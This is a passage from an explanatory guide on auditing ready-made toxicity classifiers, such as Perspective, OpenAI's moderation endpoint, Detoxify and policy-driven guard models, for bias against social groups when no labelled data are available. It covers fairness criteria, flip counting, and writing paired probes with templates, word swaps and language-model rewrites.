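# Auditing ready-made toxicity classifiers for bias when there are no labelled data from the people they will be used on

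## What a toxicity classifier does, and what an auditor without labels is missing

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, for how rude, abusive or hateful it is. Forums and publishers use these models to sort comments that arrive faster than anyone can read them, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. Many of these users adopt a classifier that somebody else built, so they also adopt the builder's choice of training texts, of people to judge those texts, and of what "toxic" means.

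An audit for bias checks whether the classifier makes more mistakes, or worse ones, about some groups of people than about others. An auditor can check this directly by collecting texts from the deployment population (the people whose texts the classifier will score, and what they write), having people label each text as toxic or not, and counting the errors for each group. Often nobody has those labels, but the auditor can still write test texts, run them through the classifier and compare the scores. How much this reveals depends on how the system turns a comment into a decision, and on how much of that process the auditor can see.

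### From comment to decision

Suppose a reader comments, "I'm deaf and the captions here are a joke," under a local newspaper's article about a cinema. The newspaper's software sends the comment to a toxicity classifier, which returns a score of 0.74. Before the software can act on that score, someone at the newspaper has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the software treats a text as toxic. The software would flag this comment at a threshold of 0.7 but let it through at 0.8.

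The site using a classifier chooses separately what to do after a flag. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the company's guide to its classifier, suggests filtering the content, sending it to a person for review, or intervening with the account behind it, and advises developers not to treat a score as an automatic decision to block. The forum software Discourse has a plugin that shows one notice to a user who tries to submit a toxic post and another to the moderators. A wrong flag on the cinema comment does its author little harm if the site only shows a warning, but the author loses the whole comment if the site deletes it. An auditor should find out what the site does with flagged comments before deciding how much a gap in scores matters.

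Perspective API, long the standard toxicity classifier in research, gives each comment a score, such as 0.74. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that its maker normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. No real collection of comments resembles that mix, so a score of 0.74 does not mean a 74 per cent chance that the comment is toxic. Nor does the score measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it. They also found that researchers often picked a threshold such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not report it. An audit should use the site's own threshold, if the site will disclose it.

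### What counts as toxic

Much of the field uses a definition from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective. A toxic comment is one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make you leave a discussion". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition in its experiments, and the labels in several public datasets derive from it.

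Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, whereas Jigsaw's instructions to its annotators let either one suffice. They also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made those people spend less time there, which casts doubt on the idea that toxicity drives people away. Anyone who writes a test sentence and declares it "plainly not toxic" is relying on some definition of toxicity, and the classifier's makers may have used a different one.

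Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. It attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability, while toxicity covers rudeness to anybody. "You're an idiot" is toxic but not hateful. OpenAI's classifier has separate scores for hate and harassment but none for toxicity, and OpenAI files hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, under harassment. An auditor who replaces "Muslims" with "chess players" in an insult and looks only at the hate score will find a large gap that OpenAI intended.

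### Three kinds of ready-made classifier

**Closed services** run on the provider's computers, and the auditor can only send texts and read scores, which is called black-box access. The best-known is Perspective, which will run until 31 December 2026 and stopped taking requests for access after February, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is still available. It is free, returns a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, and was not on OpenAI's list of models due for shutdown as of November 2026. OpenAI retired its older text-only moderation models on 27 October 2025, according to a developer's note at Drupal (2025), so an older audit of the endpoint may describe a model that nobody can query any more.

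Providers disclose little about how their classifiers work. Of the five commercial services that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited in *Lost in Moderation*, only Amazon had disclosed what type of model it ran. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data in general terms and acknowledges that the model may be biased towards some demographic attributes. To reduce this bias, OpenAI trained the model on sentences generated from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with a group's name to make a hateful example and with an object, such as a black blanket, to make a harmless one. Many auditors build their test sentences the same way, so a model may do well on them partly because it trained on similar ones. Chance and Chang (2026) note in *Policy Over Purpose* that OpenAI publishes the endpoint's categories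 but not the score at which content is flagged. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, often without notice.

**Open-weight classifiers** are models that anyone can download and run, so the copy being tested will not change during an audit. Hartmann and colleagues name Detoxify, from the company Unitary, as the most used, and it is still available. Its training data are also public. They consist of comments from Wikipedia and from the Civil Comments dataset, which Jigsaw released for three competitions between 2018 and 2020. An auditor can therefore count how often "Muslim" occurs in the comments that annotators called toxic, which no closed service allows. Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the page that accompanies one of the three Detoxify models, warns that a comment containing swearing will probably score as toxic even if its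 author is joking, and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. It also warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from Detoxify's software library, so auditors have to record which copy they tested.

**Open-weight guard models** are language models that screen content, and the newer ones take a written policy along with the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is not given a policy and has to infer one from thousands of labelled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard takes whatever policy the site writes and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Shieldstral takes the policy as a yes-or-no question. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word and turns them into a score, and a site can then apply a threshold to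 that score. Some guard models return much less information. WildGuard, which Chance and Chang also tested, gives only yes-or-no answers, with no category.

With a guard model, the auditor can read the definition of toxicity but has to audit that definition too. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed slurs are not a violation. Its average score then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. An audit result therefore holds only for the model and policy text tested. The model's written reasoning also deserves some suspicion, because in the same study explicit definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions. The other two kinds of classifier are still useful. OpenAI reports that guard models are slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled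 examples can still outperform its own guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard.

### How a group's name becomes a sign of abuse

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match the human labels as closely as possible. Any word that appears more often in toxic comments than in others helps predict those labels, whatever the word means. This includes insults and the names of groups that are often insulted. Suppose that 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 60% of the comments containing "gay" are, because people on that forum mostly used the word as a taunt. A model whose only input was whether the word was present would match the labels best by scoring every comment that contains it at 0.6. Real models also use the rest of the sentence, but a short neutral sentence contains little other evidence.

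Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* how such imbalances in training data lead to biased models. A well-known example comes from Garg and colleagues in 2018, who reported that a baseline toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. A site using this model would flag the first sentence and publish the second at almost any threshold.

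Those two numbers are old and don't describe any product on offer today. Jigsaw was already working on the problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared an early Perspective model with a later one, using 77,000 template sentences and other data, and found that the bias around words like "gay" was smaller in the later model but still present. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit found that commercial services still frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes the same false association, which leads to unequal treatment when a fixed threshold is applied.

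### Who suffers from which error

A false positive is a non-toxic text that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all non-toxic texts that it flags. A false negative is a toxic text that it fails to flag, and the false negative rate is the share of all toxic texts that it misses. Frequent false positives on texts about Muslims lead to the removal of ordinary talk about them, while frequent false negatives leave abuse of them up. Both errors can affect the same group. The five services in the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and also missed veiled hatred of them. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

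Recent language models can miss hateful sentences about one group more often than about others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) took labelled sentences from HateCheck, a published test suite for hate speech, and changed only the group in them. The four models tested mostly agreed with the labels, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. No other combination of group and model showed a clear gap. An audit that used only harmless sentences would not have found these gaps.

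Bias can also affect the people who write a text, even when it mentions no group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 finding that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, and a 2021 finding that a widely used service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *How AI Fails* (2025) found more wrong flags for African American English than for standard English at any given threshold. The writer is often also the person mentioned, as with the deaf cinema-goer, but the two kinds of bias need different tests. Swapping "gay" for "straight" does not change the writer's dialect, so a classifier can pass that test and still flag half of what a community writes.

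### Why the labels are missing

If the newspaper's classifier flags 80 of 1,000 comments, the software's log records that count, but not how many of the 80 are toxic or how many of the other 920 are. An auditor needs both figures to calculate either error rate, and can get them only by having people judge the comments.

Paying people to label comments costs money, and most of it is spent on harmless ones. If one comment in a hundred is toxic, people must read about a thousand to find ten. The work can also harm those who do it. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems. Privacy is another obstacle, because to compare groups of writers, somebody must know each writer's race, religion or sexuality. Few sites record this, and many users would not want them to. A new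 forum has no comments to label yet, nor does a new section in another language on an existing forum. An outside auditor may never see the comments at all, because platforms have cut back researchers' access to data since 2024, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

An auditor can borrow a public labelled dataset, but its labels describe other people's texts and often follow a different definition of toxicity. The same review reports that, on tweets from the US Congress, Perspective's agreement with human coders of political incivility never rose above an F1 score of 0.33 at any threshold (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Good results in one language are also little evidence of good results in another. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Even strong agreement can mislead, because many public toxicity labels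 come from the annotation scheme that also produced Perspective's training data, so a high score may show only that the classifier reproduces that scheme. Annotators also disagree among themselves, and the people who labelled Wikipedia comments may judge a text differently from the members of a forum for deaf gamers.

An auditor without labels therefore works with probes, texts that serve only to test the classifier, and proceeds in roughly this order:

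1. Record the classifier, its version or the date, the threshold, any written policy and the action that follows a flag.
2. Choose the groups and the type of error, and settle what scores alone can show about them.
3. Write the probes, many of them in pairs that differ only in the group they refer to.
4. Check that both texts in each pair deserve the same label.
5. Send the probes and measure the differences in scores and flags.
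6. Test separately for what word swaps miss, such as dialect and implied hostility.
7. Repeat the measurement with different probes.
8. Pay for human labels where the answer still depends on them.
9. Report the result, act on it, and repeat the audit when the classifier changes.

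## What scores alone can and cannot show

The easiest evidence to collect is the number of flags on real comments. A site already has its users' comments, and a word search will find the ones that mention a given group. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 comments that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B, and the classifier flags 200 of the first set and 100 of the second. The gap may be due to bias, but a classifier that made no mistakes would produce the same counts if 200 of the first set and 100 of the second were toxic.

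### Two worlds with the same scores

Perhaps people write more abuse about A, and all 300 flagged comments are toxic while all the others are harmless. Both false positive rates are then 0. But if only 100 of A's 200 flagged comments are toxic, A has 900 harmless comments, the 800 that the classifier let through and the 100 that it wrongly flagged. A's false positive rate is then 100/900, or 11.1%, and B's is still 0.

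| | Accurate world, A | Accurate world, B | Biased world, A | Biased world, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and toxic | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged but harmless | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All harmless comments | 800 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 0% |

An auditor without labels sees only the top two rows, which are the same in both worlds. Every comment could have the same score in both, so a different threshold or a more sophisticated analysis of the scores won't show which world the auditor is in. The worlds differ only in whether 100 of the comments are toxic, and somebody has to read those comments to find out.

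The counts don't even show which group the classifier treats worse. If all 200 of A's flagged comments are toxic and all 100 of B's are harmless, the classifier's false positive rate is 100/1,000, or 10%, for B and zero for A, although it flags A twice as often. The classifier might also have missed any amount of abuse in the unflagged comments.

Flag counts still show whose comments the site acts on more often. An auditor can learn more from them with an outside estimate of the base rate, the share of comments that are toxic. If at most 120 of A's 1,000 comments are toxic, then at least 80 of the 200 flags fell on harmless ones, and the false positive rate is at least 80/880, or about 9.1%. However, a trustworthy base rate usually comes from a labelled sample.

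### Which fairness criteria need labels

The research literature has names for these comparisons. *Demographic parity* holds when the classifier flags the same share of each group's texts:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

An auditor can check demographic parity from flags alone. In the example, the two groups' flag rates are 0.20 and 0.10, so the classifier violates demographic parity in both worlds, including the one where it makes no errors.

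*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal flag rates only among texts that are alike in some respect L, which the auditor accepts as a legitimate reason for treating texts differently:

P(flag | A, L = l) = P(flag | B, L = l), for every value l

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates this with courts that detain defendants, comparing black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. This criterion also needs no labels, as long as the auditor can observe L.

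*Equalised odds* compares error rates. It holds when the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(flag | A, non-toxic) = P(flag | B, non-toxic)
P(flag | A, toxic) = P(flag | B, toxic)

Equalised odds is the only one of the three criteria that distinguishes the accurate world from the biased one, and the only one that needs labels. Two recent papers on auditing through queries, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), state this requirement. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) also note in *Prompt Fairness* that, for language models in general, an auditor without true answers can measure how outputs differ between groups but not how accuracy differs.

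Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds because they thought demographic parity had two serious flaws. First, parity permits plainly unfair decisions as long as both groups are flagged at the same rate. For example, a classifier satisfies parity if it flags 100 toxic comments about group A and 100 harmless comments about group B, out of 1,000 comments about each. Second, parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups have different base rates.

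Base rates of toxicity normally differ between comments about different social groups, because some groups attract far more abuse than others. They also depend heavily on where the texts come from. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain, a public dataset of labelled posts, for neutral words that name marginalised groups, and found that annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing them as hate speech. Even a perfect classifier would flag most of those sentences, so an auditor would find a large gap between its flag rate there and its rate on ordinary posts about the majority.

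### How heavy flagging can look fair

Auditors do use the criteria that need no labels. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared four closed services on demographic parity and conditional statistical parity. They counted a text as unsafe if any of a service's categories scored 0.5 or more, and included a random baseline. Google's text moderation service had gaps near zero, close to those of the random baseline, so it looked fair on these measures.

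Resembling a random baseline does little to recommend a service, because a coin toss is useless for moderation even though it flags every group equally often on average. Google's service also flagged far more texts than the other three, and heavy flagging limits the gap between groups. If a service flags 96% of the texts about one group, it cannot flag texts about any other group more than 4 percentage points more often. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold to 0.7, Google's service looked less fair, as one would expect if the lower threshold had been flagging nearly everything and hiding differences in the underlying scores.

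The purpose of the service is probably part of the explanation. Google Cloud's documentation page *Moderate text* describes scores for harmful content and for topics that may be sensitive. The categories include "Health", "Religion & Belief", "Politics", "Finance" and "Legal". If a text counts as unsafe whenever any category reaches 0.5, a polite question about health insurance could count as unsafe. An auditor should therefore decide which categories the site will act on before counting any flags.

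The topic categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Hartmann and colleagues used only the categories that best matched each dataset's labels, and Google's service still flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, while missing only 1.8% of the toxic ones. On a set of 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385. At most 200 of those were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless texts, or 92.5%. As before, the known base rate is enough to show how badly a service can treat a group, even when no other group's flag rate could be much higher.

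Even with labels, the gap between groups is not enough to judge a classifier. Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier which gives every case the same answer trivially satisfies equalised odds, since its false positive rate is either 100% for every group or 0% for every group. Labels do let an auditor see those rates as well as the difference between them. When there are no labels, the auditor should at least report each group's flag rate next to the gap, so that readers can spot a service that flags almost everything.

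Conditional statistical parity is meant to give a fairer comparison, but its value depends entirely on the choice of L. If L were the true label, the criterion would be equalised odds. Achara and Chhabra used the output of a second classifier, which estimates how favourably a text portrays the people in it. This second model may have learned the same false associations as the classifier under test. If, in the biased world, it rated exactly the 300 flagged comments as unfavourable, the classifier would flag 100% of unfavourable comments and 0% of the rest in both groups. Conditional statistical parity would hold perfectly, but A's false positive rate would still be 11.1%. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that a decision-maker can game the criterion by choosing a convenient factor. An auditor who uses it therefore has to justify the choice of L, which is hard to do when L comes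 from a second unaudited classifier.

### What a flip proves

Paired probes avoid the problem of different base rates, because the auditor compares a text with another version of the same text. For example, the auditor can replace "deaf" with "French" in the cinema comment, "I'm deaf and the captions here are a joke." The two comments seem to deserve the same label, whatever one thinks of the tone. This same-label assumption fails for some pairs, such as those that involve stereotypes, so the auditor has to check each pair before relying on it.

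Suppose the classifier flags the comment with "deaf" and lets the one with "French" through. This result is a flip, and exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, but the auditor does not know which. The classifier wrongly flagged the first comment if both are harmless, or wrongly passed the second if both are toxic.

Counting flips gives a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose that k of n pairs flip. Among the pairs that don't flip, the classifier is either right about both texts or wrong about both, so let m be the number of pairs where it is wrong about both. Then

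errors = k + 2m
error rate over the 2n texts = (k + 2m) / 2n

Since m could be zero, the error rate is at least k/(2n). With 200 pairs and 30 flips, the classifier is wrong about at least 30 of 400 texts, or 7.5%. The error rate is highest when m is n − k, which makes it 1 − k/(2n), or 92.5% here, so the flips rule out very few of the error rates above 7.5%.

The 7.5% flip rate applies to the probes, and the rate on real comments may be higher or lower. The 7.5% figure also combines false positives with false negatives. Suppose the classifier flags the version about deaf people in 28 of the 30 flips. This is strong evidence that mentioning deafness makes a flag more likely, but the harm depends on the texts. If they are harmless, the site is wrongly removing comments about deaf people, and if they are insults, it is wrongly publishing insults about the comparison group.

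An auditor can often settle this by writing texts whose correct label is obvious, such as "My neighbour is deaf and teaches chemistry." A probe with an answer fixed in advance is a known-answer test. If all the probes are harmless, every flag is a false positive, and the auditor can calculate a false positive rate for each group. This rate includes flags from pairs where the classifier flags both texts. The auditor's judgement serves as the label, which is reasonable for a sentence about a chemistry teacher but much less so for a sarcastic joke.

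The reasoning about flips also applies when two classifiers disagree about the same text. If both are supposed to apply the same definition and only one flags the text, one of them is wrong. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) ran more than 1.3 million generated sentences, covering 125 groups, through seven systems and found markedly different results for identical sentences, especially for some groups. In practice, systems' definitions often differ, so a newspaper choosing between services would have to check that their definitions match before calling a disagreement an error.

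Unlike labelled comments, well-made pairs also let the auditor attribute a difference in the result to the group, because nothing else changes within a pair. Hartmann and colleagues note that inferring bias from error rates means assuming that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to classify. If the comments about one group happen to include more borderline cases, the classifier will make more mistakes on them even if it ignores the group entirely. Relatedly, Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, which perhaps deserve different verdicts on fairness, can produce identical statistics for groups, labels and predictions.

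### Why a pass proves much less

A flip proves an error, but the absence of flips does not show that the classifier is accurate. If it gives every text the same score, no pair will ever flip. At a threshold of 0.7, the site will flag every harmless comment if that score is 0.9, and publish all the abuse if it is 0.1.

Garg and colleagues trained a model that comes close to this by replacing a list of identity terms with a single placeholder, so its input showed that a comment named a group but not which one. Their ordinary model had given "Some people are gay" a very high score and "Some people are straight" a very low one. The placeholder model gave 0.61 to both, and to the versions about Jewish people and Muslim people, so its gap on these sentences is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it wrongly flags all four, while the ordinary model wrongly flags only one.

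Four sentences are only an illustration. On real comments that named a group, the models with smaller gaps between pairs were better than the ordinary model at passing harmless comments and worse at catching toxic ones. An auditor who tests only the most familiar identity terms may also be testing the ones that the developer has already fixed. In the example, "Christian" was not on the list of replaced terms, and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16. A "Muslim" and "Jewish" pair would show no difference, while a "Muslim" and "Christian" pair would flip. Across the terms that Garg and colleagues had kept off the list, the average gap was 0.090, against 0.091 for the ordinary model, so the method had barely reduced it.

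Garg and colleagues argue that a classifier can pass either the swapped-pair test or equalised odds while completely failing the other. On a forum where people mention being gay only in posts about relationships, and being deaf only in posts about captions, a classifier might label every post correctly and so satisfy equalised odds. But if an auditor swaps "gay" and "deaf", producing posts unlike any on the forum, the classifier might get all of them wrong, and the label would change in every pair.

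The classifier could instead ignore both words, get every relationship post right and get every captions post wrong. No pair would flip, because swapping the words would never change the result. But all the errors would be on posts that mention deafness, so the classifier would violate equalised odds as badly as possible. This case should worry the newspaper more, because it affects real users writing about their usual topics. The opposite case harms nobody until somebody posts a comment like the swapped ones.

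The two tests have given opposite results in experiments with real toxicity classifiers. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained models on Civil Comments. Their ordinary model flagged comments about women 2.79 percentage points less often than comments about men, so an auditor comparing real comments would have found bias against men. But when they changed the gender in a comment, the female version was 0.89 points more likely to be flagged, so an auditor using paired probes would have found bias against women.

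Different base rates could explain some of that, because the share of toxic comments was not the same for women and men. They cannot explain all of it, because among comments labelled toxic, the model caught those about women 2.77 points less often, whereas changing the gender to female made it 2.33 points more likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues then trained a model on the original comments and gender-swapped copies. The gap between pairs shrank from 0.89 to 0.25 points, while the gap in flag rates on real comments went from 2.79 to 3.02, a change within the variation between training runs. Adding extra examples of the under-represented group instead cut the gap on real comments to 1.21 and widened the gap between pairs to 1.33.

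They also built a simpler model that they could control completely. It predicted people's occupations from their online biographies by giving each word a weight. When they set the weight of every explicitly gendered word to zero, swapping the gender could not change a prediction, so the gap between pairs was zero for all 28 occupations. But the gap between women and men in the real biographies remained for most occupations, because the model was still using other words that vary with gender.

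Hartmann and colleagues got similarly puzzling results from Google's service. They expected a large bias against Muslims because of its high error rates, but did not find one when they swapped identity terms in tens of thousands of sentence pairs. They suggest that related words such as "Islam", which they did not swap, may have caused the false positives, and say that the disparity needs further research.

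In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism directly on image classifiers. They used software to change a person's apparent sex in photographs of faces while keeping other features the same. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair. An ordinary classifier gave different answers for 10.26% of the pairs of original and edited photographs, while one trained to treat both versions alike did so for only 2.53%. But the second classifier violated equalised odds by more, at 51.01 percentage points compared with 47.10 for the ordinary one.

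Jung and colleagues suspected that hair length was affecting the answers, since it differs on average between women and men and their edits had not changed it. When they changed the hair length in the photographs, the ordinary classifier changed its answer for 15.27% of them and the retrained one for 20.37%. Retraining had stopped the classifier from using one cue but made it rely more on hair length. They also proved, under certain assumptions about how the images are generated, that if a classifier always treats pairs alike, its violation of equalised odds cannot exceed its sensitivity to features like hair length that the edits leave unchanged. Under those assumptions, a classifier that passes the pairs test and also ignores such features satisfies equalised odds.

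The same mechanism applies to comments as to faces. On a forum for deaf gamers, a classifier whose scores are unaffected by the word "deaf" may still react to "captions", "interpreter" or "hearing aid", and replacing "deaf" with "French" leaves those words in place. Until the auditor varies them too, finding no difference in scores between the paired comments doesn't show whether deaf users lose more harmless comments than other users.

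## Writing the probes: templates, word swaps and rewriting by language models

An auditor can make a paired probe by filling the gap in a ready-made sentence, by swapping a word in a real comment, or by having a language model rewrite the whole comment. Here is an example of each:

| Method | About a deaf person | About someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Template | My deaf neighbour has a butterfly garden. | My French neighbour has a butterfly garden. |
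| Word swap | I'm deaf and the captions here are a joke. | I'm French and the captions here are a joke. |
| Rewriting | I'm deaf and the captions here are a joke. | I'm tall and the seats here are a joke. |

The template sentence is harmless whoever it describes, but hardly anybody would post it under a newspaper article. The word swap uses a real comment, but "captions" still suggests deafness in both versions. Rewriting removes that clue, but the two texts then differ in more than the group, so a gap between their scores is harder to explain.

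Most of the expense of probing is the time people spend writing and checking the probes. Sending them costs little with any of these methods. When Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in 2024, OpenAI and Perspective charged nothing and Amazon charged $0.0001 per 100 characters, so 10,000 probes of 200 characters would have cost $2. Rate limits can matter more than price. Perspective accepted one query a second, so the same 10,000 probes would have taken nearly three hours.

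### Templates

Jigsaw's published templates, which Garg and colleagues also used, include "NAME is a ADJECTIVE" and "I hate [identity]". The words around the gap determine whether the sentence is toxic, so templates can also serve as tests with known answers.

A small set of templates can also produce many probes. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) translated the shortest of Jigsaw's sentences by hand. They dropped duplicates, since "terrible" and "horrible" became the same Dutch word, and kept 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates. Filling each template with 85 Dutch terms for social groups gave 2,890 probes.

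Few people write sentences like these. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, made the same substitutions in 25,738 pairs from Jigsaw's templates and in 9,190 pairs from MegaSpeech, a hate speech dataset with more varied sentences. The average score differences varied more on the MegaSpeech pairs. Hartmann et al. had expected this, because the group's name can interact with more context in a fuller sentence. An auditor who uses only templates may therefore miss differences that appear in ordinary comments.

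Templates also cannot be used to test for bias against groups that their author left out. HateCheck covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, but not Jewish or elderly people. Some of its sentences also differ between the groups it covers. Of its 553 templates that name a group, 132 do not exist in the same form for all seven groups, and 81 of those 132 test reclaimed slurs. When *Same Sentence, Different Construct* compared groups only on the 421 templates they all share, most of the apparent differences in false positives disappeared. Auditors should therefore fill every template with every group.

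Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (*Automated Ableism*, 2023) wrote templates for disability, which research on bias had largely neglected. Their procedure would work for any other group that has been left out. They began with ten sentences. Five are neutral, including the one about the butterfly garden, and the other five have a second gap for an emotion or an event, such as "The dinner with my [group] sibling was [event]."

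They then drew up four lists of five terms. One had clinical terms such as "hearing loss", taken from guidelines on writing about disability. Another had everyday terms such as "deaf" and "autistic", found by analysing 2,000 random tweets. The other two lists were for comparison. One had terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", and the other had common adjectives such as "good" and "new", to show whether adding any word would change the score. They also made 420 control sentences that mention no group. Finally, they corrected ungrammatical phrases such as "my hearing loss neighbour" by hand. The finished set has 1,920 sentences.

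They tested two versions of Unitary's Toxic-BERT, an open-weight toxicity classifier. Everyday disability terms raised the average score by 0.06 on one version and 0.10 on the other, compared with the control sentences. Clinical terms raised it by only 0.01 on both, so an auditor who had listed only terms like "hearing loss" and "visual impairment" would have found almost no effect. Part of the larger increase may come from "mentally handicapped", which was on the everyday list and which many readers now find insulting in any sentence. A result for each term is therefore worth reporting alongside the group's average.

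### Word swaps in real comments

Real comments contain the slang, misspellings and topics of the deployment population, and the auditor can use them without labels. The auditor draws a random sample of comments, drops the long ones, searches the rest for a word that refers to a person (the anchor), and replaces that word. The original comment is called the seed text, or seed.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped names into comments from Reddit, a fitness forum and two kinds of Facebook page. From each source they took 1,000 random comments of at most 50 words that contained a third-person singular pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced one pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures in turn, and the toxicity scores changed with the name.

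They chose pronouns as anchors because most languages (though not Japanese or Malay) have so few that a short list covers nearly all of them. Pronouns also occur in comments about almost anything. Searching for names would have biased the sample towards the cultures and social groups associated with those names. The researchers balanced female and male pronouns in the sample, but left the treatment of non-binary people to future work.

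The method also works for groups. "He parked across two spaces again" can become "My deaf neighbour parked across two spaces again" and "My French neighbour parked across two spaces again." With some seeds, naming the group changes the meaning of only one version. "He never listens" becomes a joke about deafness when it describes the deaf neighbour, so the auditor has to check whether both texts still deserve the same label.

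An auditor can instead use the identity term as the anchor, as with "deaf" in the cinema comment. This finds the situations in which people actually mention the group, but it needs a larger pool of comments. Only about one in ten of the Dutch posts that Bauer and colleagues used from a hate speech dataset contained any of their 85 terms, and the share may be lower on an ordinary forum. Because the topics differ from group to group, the auditor should put every group's term into each seed and compare the versions of that seed with each other.

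Swaps in real text can show much larger gaps than templates do. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also replaced "disability" and "disabled" in posts from Reddit and Twitter. On the original version of Toxic-BERT, the posts scored an average of 0.48 with everyday disability terms and 0.08 with terms for people without disabilities. That is a difference of 0.40, compared with the 0.06 that the same everyday terms added in templates.

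Word swaps go wrong when other words depend on the word being swapped. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", where changing "Christians" to "Jews" also requires changing "church" to "temple". In Bauer and colleagues' study, swaps from a word list turned the Dutch for "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". They also tried using a language model's probabilities to decide which swaps were plausible, but this method still accepted "coming out as young" as a variant of "coming out as female" and often got the endings of Dutch adjectives wrong.

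Hartmann and colleagues reduced such problems in their audits by using mostly short, explicit texts and 34 pairs of neutral terms. They used several terms for each group, such as "female", "woman" and "women" for women, and compared each with a term for the majority group. An auditor can read 34 pairs in a few minutes, but still has to read a sample of the finished sentences, because whether a swap makes sense depends on the rest of the sentence.

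### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change several connected details at once. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested this with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*. Given the claim that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women do not wear them, LaMDA changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim women to Jewish men. In another example, it changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed."

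Their seeds were comments of 10 to 45 words from Civil Comments. They gave LaMDA a few examples of unrelated rewriting tasks, such as making a sentence about clowns, then the comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA returned up to 16 rewrites of each comment. A program threw out rewrites that repeated the comment or the instructions, and then applied three automatic filters:

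- The BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, had to be above 0.5.
- BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, also had to be above 0.5.
- A small classifier, trained for the purpose, had to judge that the text no longer referred to the group.

The program ranked the remaining rewrites by the average of BLEU and BERTScore and kept only the best. If none passed, it tried again, up to five times.

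Three of the researchers then judged whether each rewrite was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group, whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original, and how close it was in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4. References could be implicit, as when a comment mentions a hijab but not Islam. A pair was usable if the rewrite was fluent, did not refer to the group, deserved the same label and scored at least 2 for meaning.

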